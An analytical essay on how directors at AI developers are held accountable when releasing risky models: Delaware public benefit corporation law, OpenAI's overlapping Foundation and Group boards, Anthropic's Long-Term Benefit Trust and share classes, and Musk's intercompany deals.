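Section 144 covers deals with insiders. When a board approves the release of a risky AI model, there is usually no insider on the other side, and the dispute is over how the directors weighed money against the public interest. At a public benefit corporation, section 365 governs that choice. It requires directors to balance the three interests and protects directors who are informed and disinterested. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they lose that protection if their decision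 is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

Section 365 does not define "disinterested," and the definitions SB 21 added apply only to section 144. Under section 365, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict over the balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary company. This exception is narrow, because a director's shares in an ordinary company are usually thought to align them with the other shareholders. It might cover a director whose class of shares would gain from a merger at the expense of another class.

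Because the company has a public purpose, the director in the earlier example, who owns $50 million in shares, must weigh shareholders' money against other people's safety when voting on the early release of a profitable model. Oddly, the rule treats that vote as disinterested even though some of the money is the director's own. The legislature had a practical reason for this, since otherwise any company that paid its directors in shares would lose the protection for nearly every important decision.

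Section 365 also limits damages. Many Delaware charters exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter cannot exempt them for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, failing to meet the section's balancing requirement does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the exemption covers it. A company can choose otherwise in its charter.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

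A Delaware court first ruled in writing on these duties in a sale of control in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower had to show its lenders $17 million in cash by the end of the month and could not raise the money. Two funds that held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares offered $20 million. In return, they could convert the debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and end up with nearly 85% of the company.

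Two directors chosen by one of the funds recused themselves from the first vote. A committee of three other directors hired its own lawyers and bankers. It approved the deal without a shareholder vote, although the chief executive and a company lawyer had recommended one and holders of more than half the shares had objected.

At an ordinary company, directors selling control must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because the law requires them to weigh other interests too. He left open whether courts should still apply a version of enhanced scrutiny to how reasonably directors balanced those interests, because the shareholders had not overcome section 365's protection.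 He dismissed the case for good.

The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Their only complaint about whether it was informed was that its bankers had not searched hard enough for a better offer. That complaint concerned shareholders' money, one of the three interests, and Cook held that even under the stricter standard they had to allege that the committee failed to inform itself about all three. He equated the last condition, sound judgment, with the law of waste, which requires that a company got essentially nothing for what it gave, but MPower had received badly needed cash.

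*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, concludes that boards should have significant protection when they are informed and disinterested and act with a rational purpose. That seems right, but the case was an easy one for the directors. The plaintiffs wanted more money for shareholders, and Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) notes that their complaint contained nothing specific to a public benefit corporation. No one argued in time that the board had neglected international students. A shareholder with evidence that directors ignored the public purpose would have a better case than these plaintiffs.

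### What a shareholder can still challenge

To sue to enforce the balancing requirement, that shareholder, alone or with other plaintiffs, would need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a small group of employees or a charity might hold. OpenAI Group is unlisted, so plaintiffs would need the full 2%, which was worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation of its October 2025 share sale.

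Plaintiffs who qualify to challenge the early release of the profitable model would almost certainly fail to show that no sensible person would have approved it. On Cook's reading, the test is whether the company got anything in return, and the release brings in revenue however dangerous it is.

A plaintiff who argues that a director is not disinterested must point to a benefit that other shareholders do not share. A director who owned part of a company that depended on the release might have such a benefit. Being chosen by an investor would not be enough, since Cook noted that being a party's designee does not by itself create a conflict. Now that Anthropic is listed, its directors may also benefit from SB 21's presumption, if other judges read that presumption as broadly as Will did.

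The most promising argument is that the directors were not informed. If they approved the release without asking what the safety tests had found, they did not learn about the people it might harm. A board that read the test results, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably be safe. Shareholders would need documents to prove that the directors were uninformed, and Cook faulted the MPower shareholders for never using their right to inspect company records. SB 21 also narrowed that right, mostly to formal material such as minutes and board papers, but it still covers the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. Public benefit corporations must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted their purpose.

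In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court also allowed a separate claim that Blue Bell's directors had made no good-faith effort to set up board-level monitoring of food safety, the most important risk in its business. A court might allow a similar claim against the directors of an AI developer whose board had no system for hearing about dangerous models. That claim would not depend on how the directors balanced profit and purpose, so the 2% and $2 million minimums should not apply. But it would address only whether the directors tried to oversee the risk, so a board with a working safety committee could still choose revenue over safety.

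Investors who press for the release are even harder to hold liable. Under section 144, a shareholder can sue an investor for knowingly helping directors breach their duties even when the directors themselves are protected. Section 365, however, deems protected directors to have satisfied their duties, so there is no breach for an investor to have helped with. Cook dismissed the claim against MPower's two funds for that reason.

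Even a strong case needs a shareholder willing to bring it, because the law gives shareholders the power to enforce the public purpose. Shareholders may be reluctant to sue, since winning could delay a product that would make them richer. One large shareholder of OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation, exists to serve the mission, but it would have little need to sue directors because it can replace them.

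## The charity definition: no financial stake, and OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. To remove a Group director, the Foundation's board would usually have to vote against one of its own members. Charity law has its own tests of independence, and OpenAI long required independent directors to own no equity in the business. Sitting on both boards doesn't disqualify a director under any of these tests.

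### How charity law defines independence

Charity law mainly guards against insiders paying themselves out of charitable funds. California's *Corporations Code section 5227* allows no more than 49% of a nonprofit's directors to be "interested persons." Directors are interested if the nonprofit has paid them for services in the past 12 months, or if they are close relatives or in-laws of someone it has paid. Reasonable fees for serving as a director don't count. A court can add or remove directors to correct a breach, but the breach doesn't invalidate any deal the board has made.

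The cap would do little at OpenAI. It may not apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Even if it does, it counts only pay from the nonprofit itself, and in 2024 all of the directors' pay came from related organisations. On a literal reading, even Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not an interested person.

The federal test appears on Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The return asks how many voting directors are independent, and the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* tells charities that they can't use a definition of their own. According to the IRS instructions, an independent director meets four conditions for the whole tax year:

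1. Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid them as an officer or employee.
2. They earned no more than $10,000 from those organisations as a contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director.
3. Neither they nor a family member had a transaction with the charity of a kind and size that it must report to the IRS.
4. Neither they nor a family member had a transaction like that with a related organisation, such as a company the charity controls.

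This is stricter than Nasdaq's rule on relatives. In one IRS example, a director who sits on the boards of a charity and a related organisation is not independent because the director's child earns $40,000 from a part-time job at the related organisation. Someone on both OpenAI boards with a sibling on OpenAI's research team could fail the IRS's test while passing Nasdaq's pay test.

The IRS is less strict about business dealings. A director who owns more than 35% of a law firm that billed the charity $120,000 is not independent, but a director who is an ordinary employee of the same firm would be. A director can donate any amount to the charity and still be independent. The form sets no minimum number of independent directors, and none of the four conditions mentions owning shares in a company that the charity controls.

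OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 counts eight of nine voting directors as independent, presumably everyone except Altman. Each outside director worked about five hours a week and received between $53,000 and $144,000. Reasonable board pay doesn't count against a director under the IRS's test, so the eight still qualified as independent. It is odd, though, that all of this pay came from organisations related to the charity rather than from the charity itself.

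The IRS also defines a conflict of interest narrowly, as arising when someone with authority over a charity could benefit financially from a decision. Competing duties to two organisations are not enough. In the IRS's example, a director serves two charities, one of which opposes a bill that the other may endorse. The IRS accepts that this director may be conflicted, but the director would not gain financially, so the conflict falls outside the definition. By the same reasoning, sitting on both of OpenAI's boards is not in itself a conflict of interest.

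The Foundation may still have to disclose the overlap. Charities report on Form 990 whether any of their directors have business relationships with each other, and sitting together on a company's board counts as one. Disclosing it would not change how many directors count as independent.

### OpenAI's no-equity definition

OpenAI went further than tax law required when it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. By 2023, OpenAI described its board as majority independent and said its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

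The stock exchanges accept directors who own large blocks of shares but reject some who do a lot of business with the company. OpenAI's definition did almost the opposite, excluding shareholders but not customers or suppliers. A director with no OpenAI equity could therefore count as independent while running a start-up built on its models, or owning part of a firm that sells it chips, and gain a great deal from a fast release. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

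A director with no personal stake in OpenAI may still worry about the charity's stake. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI, it also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A 10% fall in the Group's value would have cost the Foundation $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has pledged to health and to technical work on AI resilience. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

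On safety questions, Group directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests, including those of the Foundation, which is a stockholder. But a director could argue that money for the Foundation's resilience grants serves the mission, which would make the rule hard to apply.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 agreements

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) described OpenAI's earlier structure as designed to protect the primacy of the nonprofit's charitable purposes. In October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to change that structure, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review. The attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

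OpenAI published its plan on December 27, 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business," while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder, with a stake that press reports put at about $30 billion. The plan did not require most of the company's directors to be independent. It would also have ended most oversight by the attorneys general, because their authority covers charities.

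In May 2025 the nonprofit's board reversed the central part of the plan. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Jennings gives the officials more credit, saying the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The same board had announced the December plan, which would have ended its control of the business. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that outside directors can restrain a company without a regulator's backing.

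Not For Private Gain replied that month that OpenAI had not explained what kind of "control" it meant, and that the plan was otherwise mostly the same. OpenAI later announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, but the details of the nonprofit's control came from negotiations with the attorneys general.

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, after hiring outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents. It calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

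### What the agreements require of each board

The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment." The Group's own board decides who meets that standard.

The definition resembles the general part of Nasdaq's rule but has none of the automatic disqualifications, so it sets no dollar limits, no look-back period and no separate rule for relatives. It also doesn't prohibit directors from owning shares, so the Group could pay them in stock, as many listed companies do, and still find them independent. The words "relationship or interest" could cover the customers and suppliers that the no-equity definition left out, but only if the board thinks a particular tie matters.

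OpenAI's current account of its structure lists its independent directors without defining independence, and it no longer includes the no-equity rule. In effect, the board now judges its own members by a broad standard, which has replaced a narrow one that anyone could check. Not For Private Gain objects to letting the board decide who is independent, because OpenAI already calls some directors independent despite their ties to it through other companies. It calls for the attorneys general to scrutinise the board's findings.

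California's agreement reserves three of the Group's committees entirely for independent directors:

- Audit and risk
- Compensation
- Nominating and governance

Altman therefore can't sit on the committees that handle execut pay and nominations. Anthropic's nominating committee, by contrast, includes its president. If OpenAI listed as a controlled company, the agreement would still require the independent majority and committees that an exchange would waive. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

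The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. California's agreement has no independence test for the Foundation's directors, but it requires some of them to stay off the Group's board. The committee's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board, and within a year so must "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states the requirement as at least two directors, including the chair. The minimum stays at two even if the Foundation's board grows.

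Anyone on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each, including how to avoid favouring the company. The training comes from outside lawyers and the Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company these directors oversee.

### The same director with two duties

A director who sits on both boards owes loyalty only to the mission when acting for the Foundation. When acting for the Group, the same director must also weigh shareholders' financial interests and other interests, except on safety and security. The Foundation and the Group have the same stated mission, which makes the two roles more similar, but only the Group has investors who expect a return.

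The safety exception helps most when everyone agrees that a question is about safety. Lobbying is less clearly a safety question, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering it. Suppose a state proposes mandatory testing of new AI models, which would delay a release and cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales. If the board treats lobbying as an ordinary business matter, a Group director may count the lost sales as a reason to oppose the bill. As a Foundation director, the same person should ask whether the bill would benefit humanity and, if so, whether the Group directors who fought it should keep their seats, which would mean judging their own vote.

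The agreement could also bring the two roles into conflict in another way. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, for free, the research, models and staff that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if they can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation wanted fifty of the Group's engineers to search for dangerous flaws in its models, its board would have the formal authority to insist, but nine of its eleven directors are also responsible for the work those engineers would leave undone at the Group. Such a dispute might never reach a vote. Not For Private Gain describes a similar risk with the Foundation's resilience grants, which might avoid useful safety research that exposed costly problems in OpenAI's own models.

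If most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove Group directors would do little for the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The overlap between the boards could make the directors more independent of investors while leaving the charity with no real check on them.

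### Kolter's seat and the 2026 appointments

Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Both agreements let him attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives all the information that the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything more they are given about safety. He has no vote there, but he also has no duty to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. These rights don't give him access to information that managers withhold from the Group's directors.

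In July 2026 David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards. Taylor said in a statement quoted by Dina that the two bankers' experience would be useful as OpenAI gained customers worldwide, which is a better reason to put them on the company's board than on the charity's.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on September 9. The agreements guarantee only the committee's chair access to the Group's meetings, so Christiano's seat at them as a non-voting observer depends on OpenAI's own arrangements.

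| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| After the July appointments | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After the September appointment | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The number of people on both boards rose from seven to nine in the months before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second Foundation-only director. Their share of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%. Kolter and Christiano would need support from four of the nine to form a majority of the full board.

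OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving on that board alone, which suggests that an existing director would leave the Group's board. Instead, OpenAI appointed a newcomer. That satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's is less clear because a "current" director could mean someone already on the board when OpenAI signed. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. A newcomer may be the better choice, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with expertise in the Foundation's safety role.

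Christiano's published views make him unlikely to be a figurehead. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The statement is some evidence of independence in fact, but it is limited evidence because publishing a warning is easier than voting to stop a product that colleagues want to sell.

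### The arguments over overlap

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep its commercial success aligned with its mission. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

There is a reasonable case for having some directors serve on both boards. A charity board with no members in common with the company might learn about new models mainly from reports that managers chose to send. Directors who serve on both boards hear the company's plans early and can bring up the mission before a decision is final. Two separate boards could also spend months arguing while competitors moved ahead.

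However, Kolter's seat shows that a Foundation director can attend the Group's meetings and read its papers without joining its board. The main remaining argument for putting the same directors on both boards is that it helps avoid disputes. Some disputes are wasteful, but a charity that controls a company in order to restrain it should expect to disagree with it sometimes.

Neither California's agreement nor Jennings's statement explains why the overlap was accepted. Jennings's stated aims were to put safety ahead of investors' financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it a fair share of the money and access to the technology. The written terms could meet all of these aims without separate boards, and OpenAI's original plan had offered far less. The training and the Foundation-only seats suggest that both offices saw a risk in the overlap.

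The attorneys general may have relied on their own supervision to deal with it. Under the agreement, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior managers from the Group must be available every quarter. If Foundation directors betrayed the mission, the attorneys general could take them to court.

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It argues that directors who seek a higher valuation for the company can't be expected to put the charity's mission first. It also suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it came about seven weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record. The timing is weak evidence about how he will vote.

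Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 seems to contradict this, though he returned within days.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that with so many directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A ban on equity would not solve this problem, because directors who own no shares can still be dazzled.

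Aprill also said that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. As remedies, Not For Private Gain has proposed that OpenAI report publicly on how directors manage their two roles, and that the attorneys general require the Safety and Security Committee to record its reasons for important decisions, such as whether to allow a release. Those records could show whether the committee had considered only the mission.

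## Who appoints and removes the director: trusts and controlling founders

A director is independent of their appointer if the appointer cannot make them lose the seat over how they vote. Tests for payments, friendships or shareholdings do not measure this. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes at an AI developer and recruits a retired judge to the board. The judge had never met the founder, owns no shares and does no business with the company, so she passes all of these tests. The founder can still leave her off the ballot at the next annual meeting, and the other shareholders don't have enough votes to keep her on the board.

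The power to remove directors usually matters more than the power to appoint them. US presidents choose federal judges but cannot dismiss them, and judges often rule against the president who chose them. Most directors of large US companies serve one-year terms, and Delaware's default rule also lets holders of a majority of the votes remove a director mid-term without giving a reason. A seat at a large technology company pays several hundred thousand dollars a year and can lead to other seats, so even a director who arrives with no ties soon has a reason to want to keep it.

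### Bebchuk and Hamdani on controlling shareholders

Corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argued in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that this dependence undermines independent directors when investors need them most. Investors need them most when a controlling shareholder's interests diverge from everyone else's, for example when the company buys a business from the controller. The controller decides who joins the board and who stays, so the controller can pick people likely to be sympathetic, and a director who wants another term has a reason to remain so.

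Directors have only weak incentives to resist a controller. They rarely pay damages out of their own pockets, and although a reputation for standing up to controllers may please investors, controllers choose the directors at such companies. Delaware law nonetheless requires more than election by a controller to show that a director is dependent, under both the Martha Stewart case and the 2025 amendment.

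Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed making some directors answer to outside investors, who could elect them, veto the controller's candidates, or decide whether a director serves another term. These directors would have a special role only in decisions where the controller has a conflict of interest. The controller would still choose most of the board and set the company's strategy.

Several countries give minority shareholders more say in electing directors. Since 2014 Britain has given outside shareholders a separate vote on independent directors at companies with a controlling shareholder, although the controller can still elect a rejected candidate in a second vote after a delay. Israel requires companies to have outside directors, whose election normally needs the support of most of the minority's votes. Italy reserves at least one board seat for a candidate from a minority shareholders' list.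 Hong Kong's rule of one vote per share for independent directors also gives outside shareholders more influence.

One objection is that directors elected by different groups may form camps, leading managers to share less with the board and settle matters before meetings. Another is that outside investors are often passive, which could leave the choice of directors to hedge funds with short-term aims. Founders also say that investors knew the terms when they bought and may have done well from them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, that since 1980 newly listed technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures help explain why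 investors keep accepting founder control, but they don't show that it caused the returns, because founders of promising companies can demand more votes.

Limiting the special directors to conflicted decisions answers much of this concern, since a founder keeps control over ordinary business. But the same limit makes the proposal a poor check on commercial pressure, because releasing a risky model early is ordinary business. Directors who answer to outside investors may also want the revenue more than the founder does. To resist commercial pressure, a director needs to be appointed by someone other than a founder, manager or investor. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make such appointments.

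### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic explains in its account of the Trust that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough. The legal form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore separated the votes that choose directors from the shares that earn money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
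|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
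| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, have no vote on directors, so they can't vote out one who costs them money. Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both have contracts with Anthropic that could give them influence. The general vote now also decides the seat of Yasmin Razavi, who was the preferred shareholders' director before the listing, so the founders can replace her whenever they agree to.

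The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Issuing more stock cannot dilute their special share, and they keep it no matter how many other shares they sell or give away. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity.

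The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares. Each owned about 240 million when Anthropic filed its prospectus, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion company has about 18 billion shares, and Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of them without voting rights. The founders would therefore have around 14% of the Class A vote, which would bring them to roughly 57% of the general vote. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities.

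If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter overrides that rule, directors elected by ordinary shareholders would become much harder to remove when those shareholders gain the power to elect them.

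### Who chooses the trustees

The Trust has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors by majority vote. Neither the founders nor the shareholders vote on trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment, and Anthropic has said that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic."

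When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, it called the trustees independent of managers and investors. They are closer than Anthropic's directors to being independent of whoever appoints them. A trustee who angers the chief executive keeps the seat as long as the other trustees want them to stay. The one-year term weakens this independence, because a trustee who disagrees with the others could be gone within months.

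Anthropic chose the first trustees, and a body that picks its own successors can keep its founder's outlook for a long time. Consultation also lets the company suggest names and raise objections. This gives the company far less power than a vote would, but part-time trustees may have few other ways to learn which candidates understand the company.

None of the four current trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Bernanke is an economist. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat is vacant. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the Trust's first members but left in April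 2024.

Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Kingston, a business ethics professor, has a similar worry about the Trust and the risk of losing control of AI, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning of that risk. Trustees mainly pick directors, so they don't need to evaluate models themselves. But they have to recognise when those directors are accepting weak reassurances from managers. That is hard without technical knowledge, which trustees don't gain by being independent of the founders.

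### The seat the Trust does not fully control

The Trust has full control over only three of its four seats, one short of a board majority. If it appoints someone to the fourth seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. Anthropic's employees then decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

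Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model and the Trust thinks it is unsafe. The three directors elected by the general vote support the release, and so does the director in the conditional seat. The Trust can replace its other three directors, but that would not change the result because it also needs the vote from the conditional seat. If it tries to remove that director and the nominating committee objects, the question goes to the staff. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, though she cannot block a removal alone.

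The employees' vote is a safeguard against trustees who act rashly or lose sight of the company's purpose. Staff know the models well, and many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission. But they are also paid partly in shares, so a delayed release could cost them money, and they work for the managers whom the Trust would be trying to restrain. OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's might decide differently, but the rule leaves the final decision to people who are themselves under commercial pressure.

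The Trust's influence comes mainly through these seats. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to warn the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives trustees time to press or replace their directors but does not let them cancel the transfer themselves.

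### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic always intended the Trust to have a "failsafe", which its lawyers described in 2023. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

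In 2024 critics argued that this might leave the Trust powerless. If the threshold was low enough, a few large investors such as Amazon and Google could abolish the Trust once it became inconvenient, and trustees who knew that might never try to use their power. Outsiders could not judge the risk without seeing the terms.

An earlier version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set two routes for changing the Trust's powers, both with high thresholds. One required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The other required several groups to agree separately, including half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The founders also had to agree by a large majority. An investor with a large non-voting stake could not have used either route.

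In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that treated the investors' power to terminate the Trust as a "kill switch." By early October 2026, the charter no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the Trust without its consent. loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed the agreement publicly on October 26.

The filings weaken the critique as it applies to Amazon and Google, since neither has a general vote, but strengthen it as it applies to the founders and employees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting these two groups together overrule the Trust. His summary does not give the vote required, and part of what he describes may be the procedure for the conditional seat. If the power extends further, the managers the Trust oversees and their staff could set it aside. They may care more about the mission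 than a cloud company does, but they are less independent of management than any investor.

A trust's power is also limited by how well it can be enforced. Suppose the trustees stopped looking for directors and in practice let the founders fill every seat. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders could sue to enforce the agreement only if they had held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year and kept that much throughout the lawsuit. The pool excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. At the offering price, 10% would cost roughly $100 billion, and investors who first bought at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. Usually only the largest index-fund managers hold close to 10% of a company this size, and they rarely sue.

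The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can enforce the agreement in court without meeting the 10% test. The trustees could do so if Anthropic ignored their choice of director. But when the trustees and founders agree to let the Trust's role lapse, everyone exempt from the test has already consented.

### How the Trust has used its seats

The Trust has sometimes been slow to fill vacancies. Jason Matheny, another of the first trustees, left in December 2023, and months later the Trust had still not replaced him or Christiano. It also took time to fill the board seat Luke Muehlhauser left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later joined the Trust but is no longer a trustee.

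Anthropic had promised that the Trust would choose a majority of the board by September 2027, according to Kingston. It met that deadline early. In February 2026, the Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors, and on April 14 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors a majority.

It was hard to tell which four directors the Trust had chosen. When Chris Liddell joined in February, Anthropic said that shareholders and the Trust both elect directors but didn't make clear which had chosen him. Kingston came to think that Anthropic might be counting Daniela Amodei among the Trust's directors. Later, loops concluded from the charter that the Trust's four were Liddell, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps, which seems more likely. Unless outsiders know who the Trust's directors are, they cannot judge whether those directors act independently.

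The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on May 22. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and his seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke tied votes as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. He could therefore have prevailed against all three of the Trust's directors on an ordinary question. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

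Delaware law requires a board to approve changes to the charter before shareholders vote on them. The Trust's fourth seat was empty while Anthropic prepared for its listing and drew up the terms of the founders' 50.1% share. There is no public evidence of a split over those terms, and a fourth Trust director might well have supported them. Still, the board was redesigning control of the company while the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to.

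It is unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived the new charter that took effect with the listing. If it did, any vacancy among the Trust's four seats gives the chief executive the deciding vote. If it did not, a tied board cannot act. A deadlock would favour caution on steps that need the board's approval, but managers could still do anything that does not need it.

The Trust now has directors in place and a published agreement, which is more than its 2024 critics expected. But as far as the public record shows, it has not removed a director or forced a decision on managers who opposed it.

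### Deals between Musk's companies

SpaceX has no comparable body. Elon Musk has enough votes to decide every seat on its board, so every outside director, including those the board found independent under Nasdaq's rules, depends on him for another term.

This matters most when SpaceX deals with another of Musk's companies. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, Musk's AI developer, which had bought his social network X a few months earlier. SpaceX then acquired xAI in February 2026 in exchange for shares. Press reports said the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

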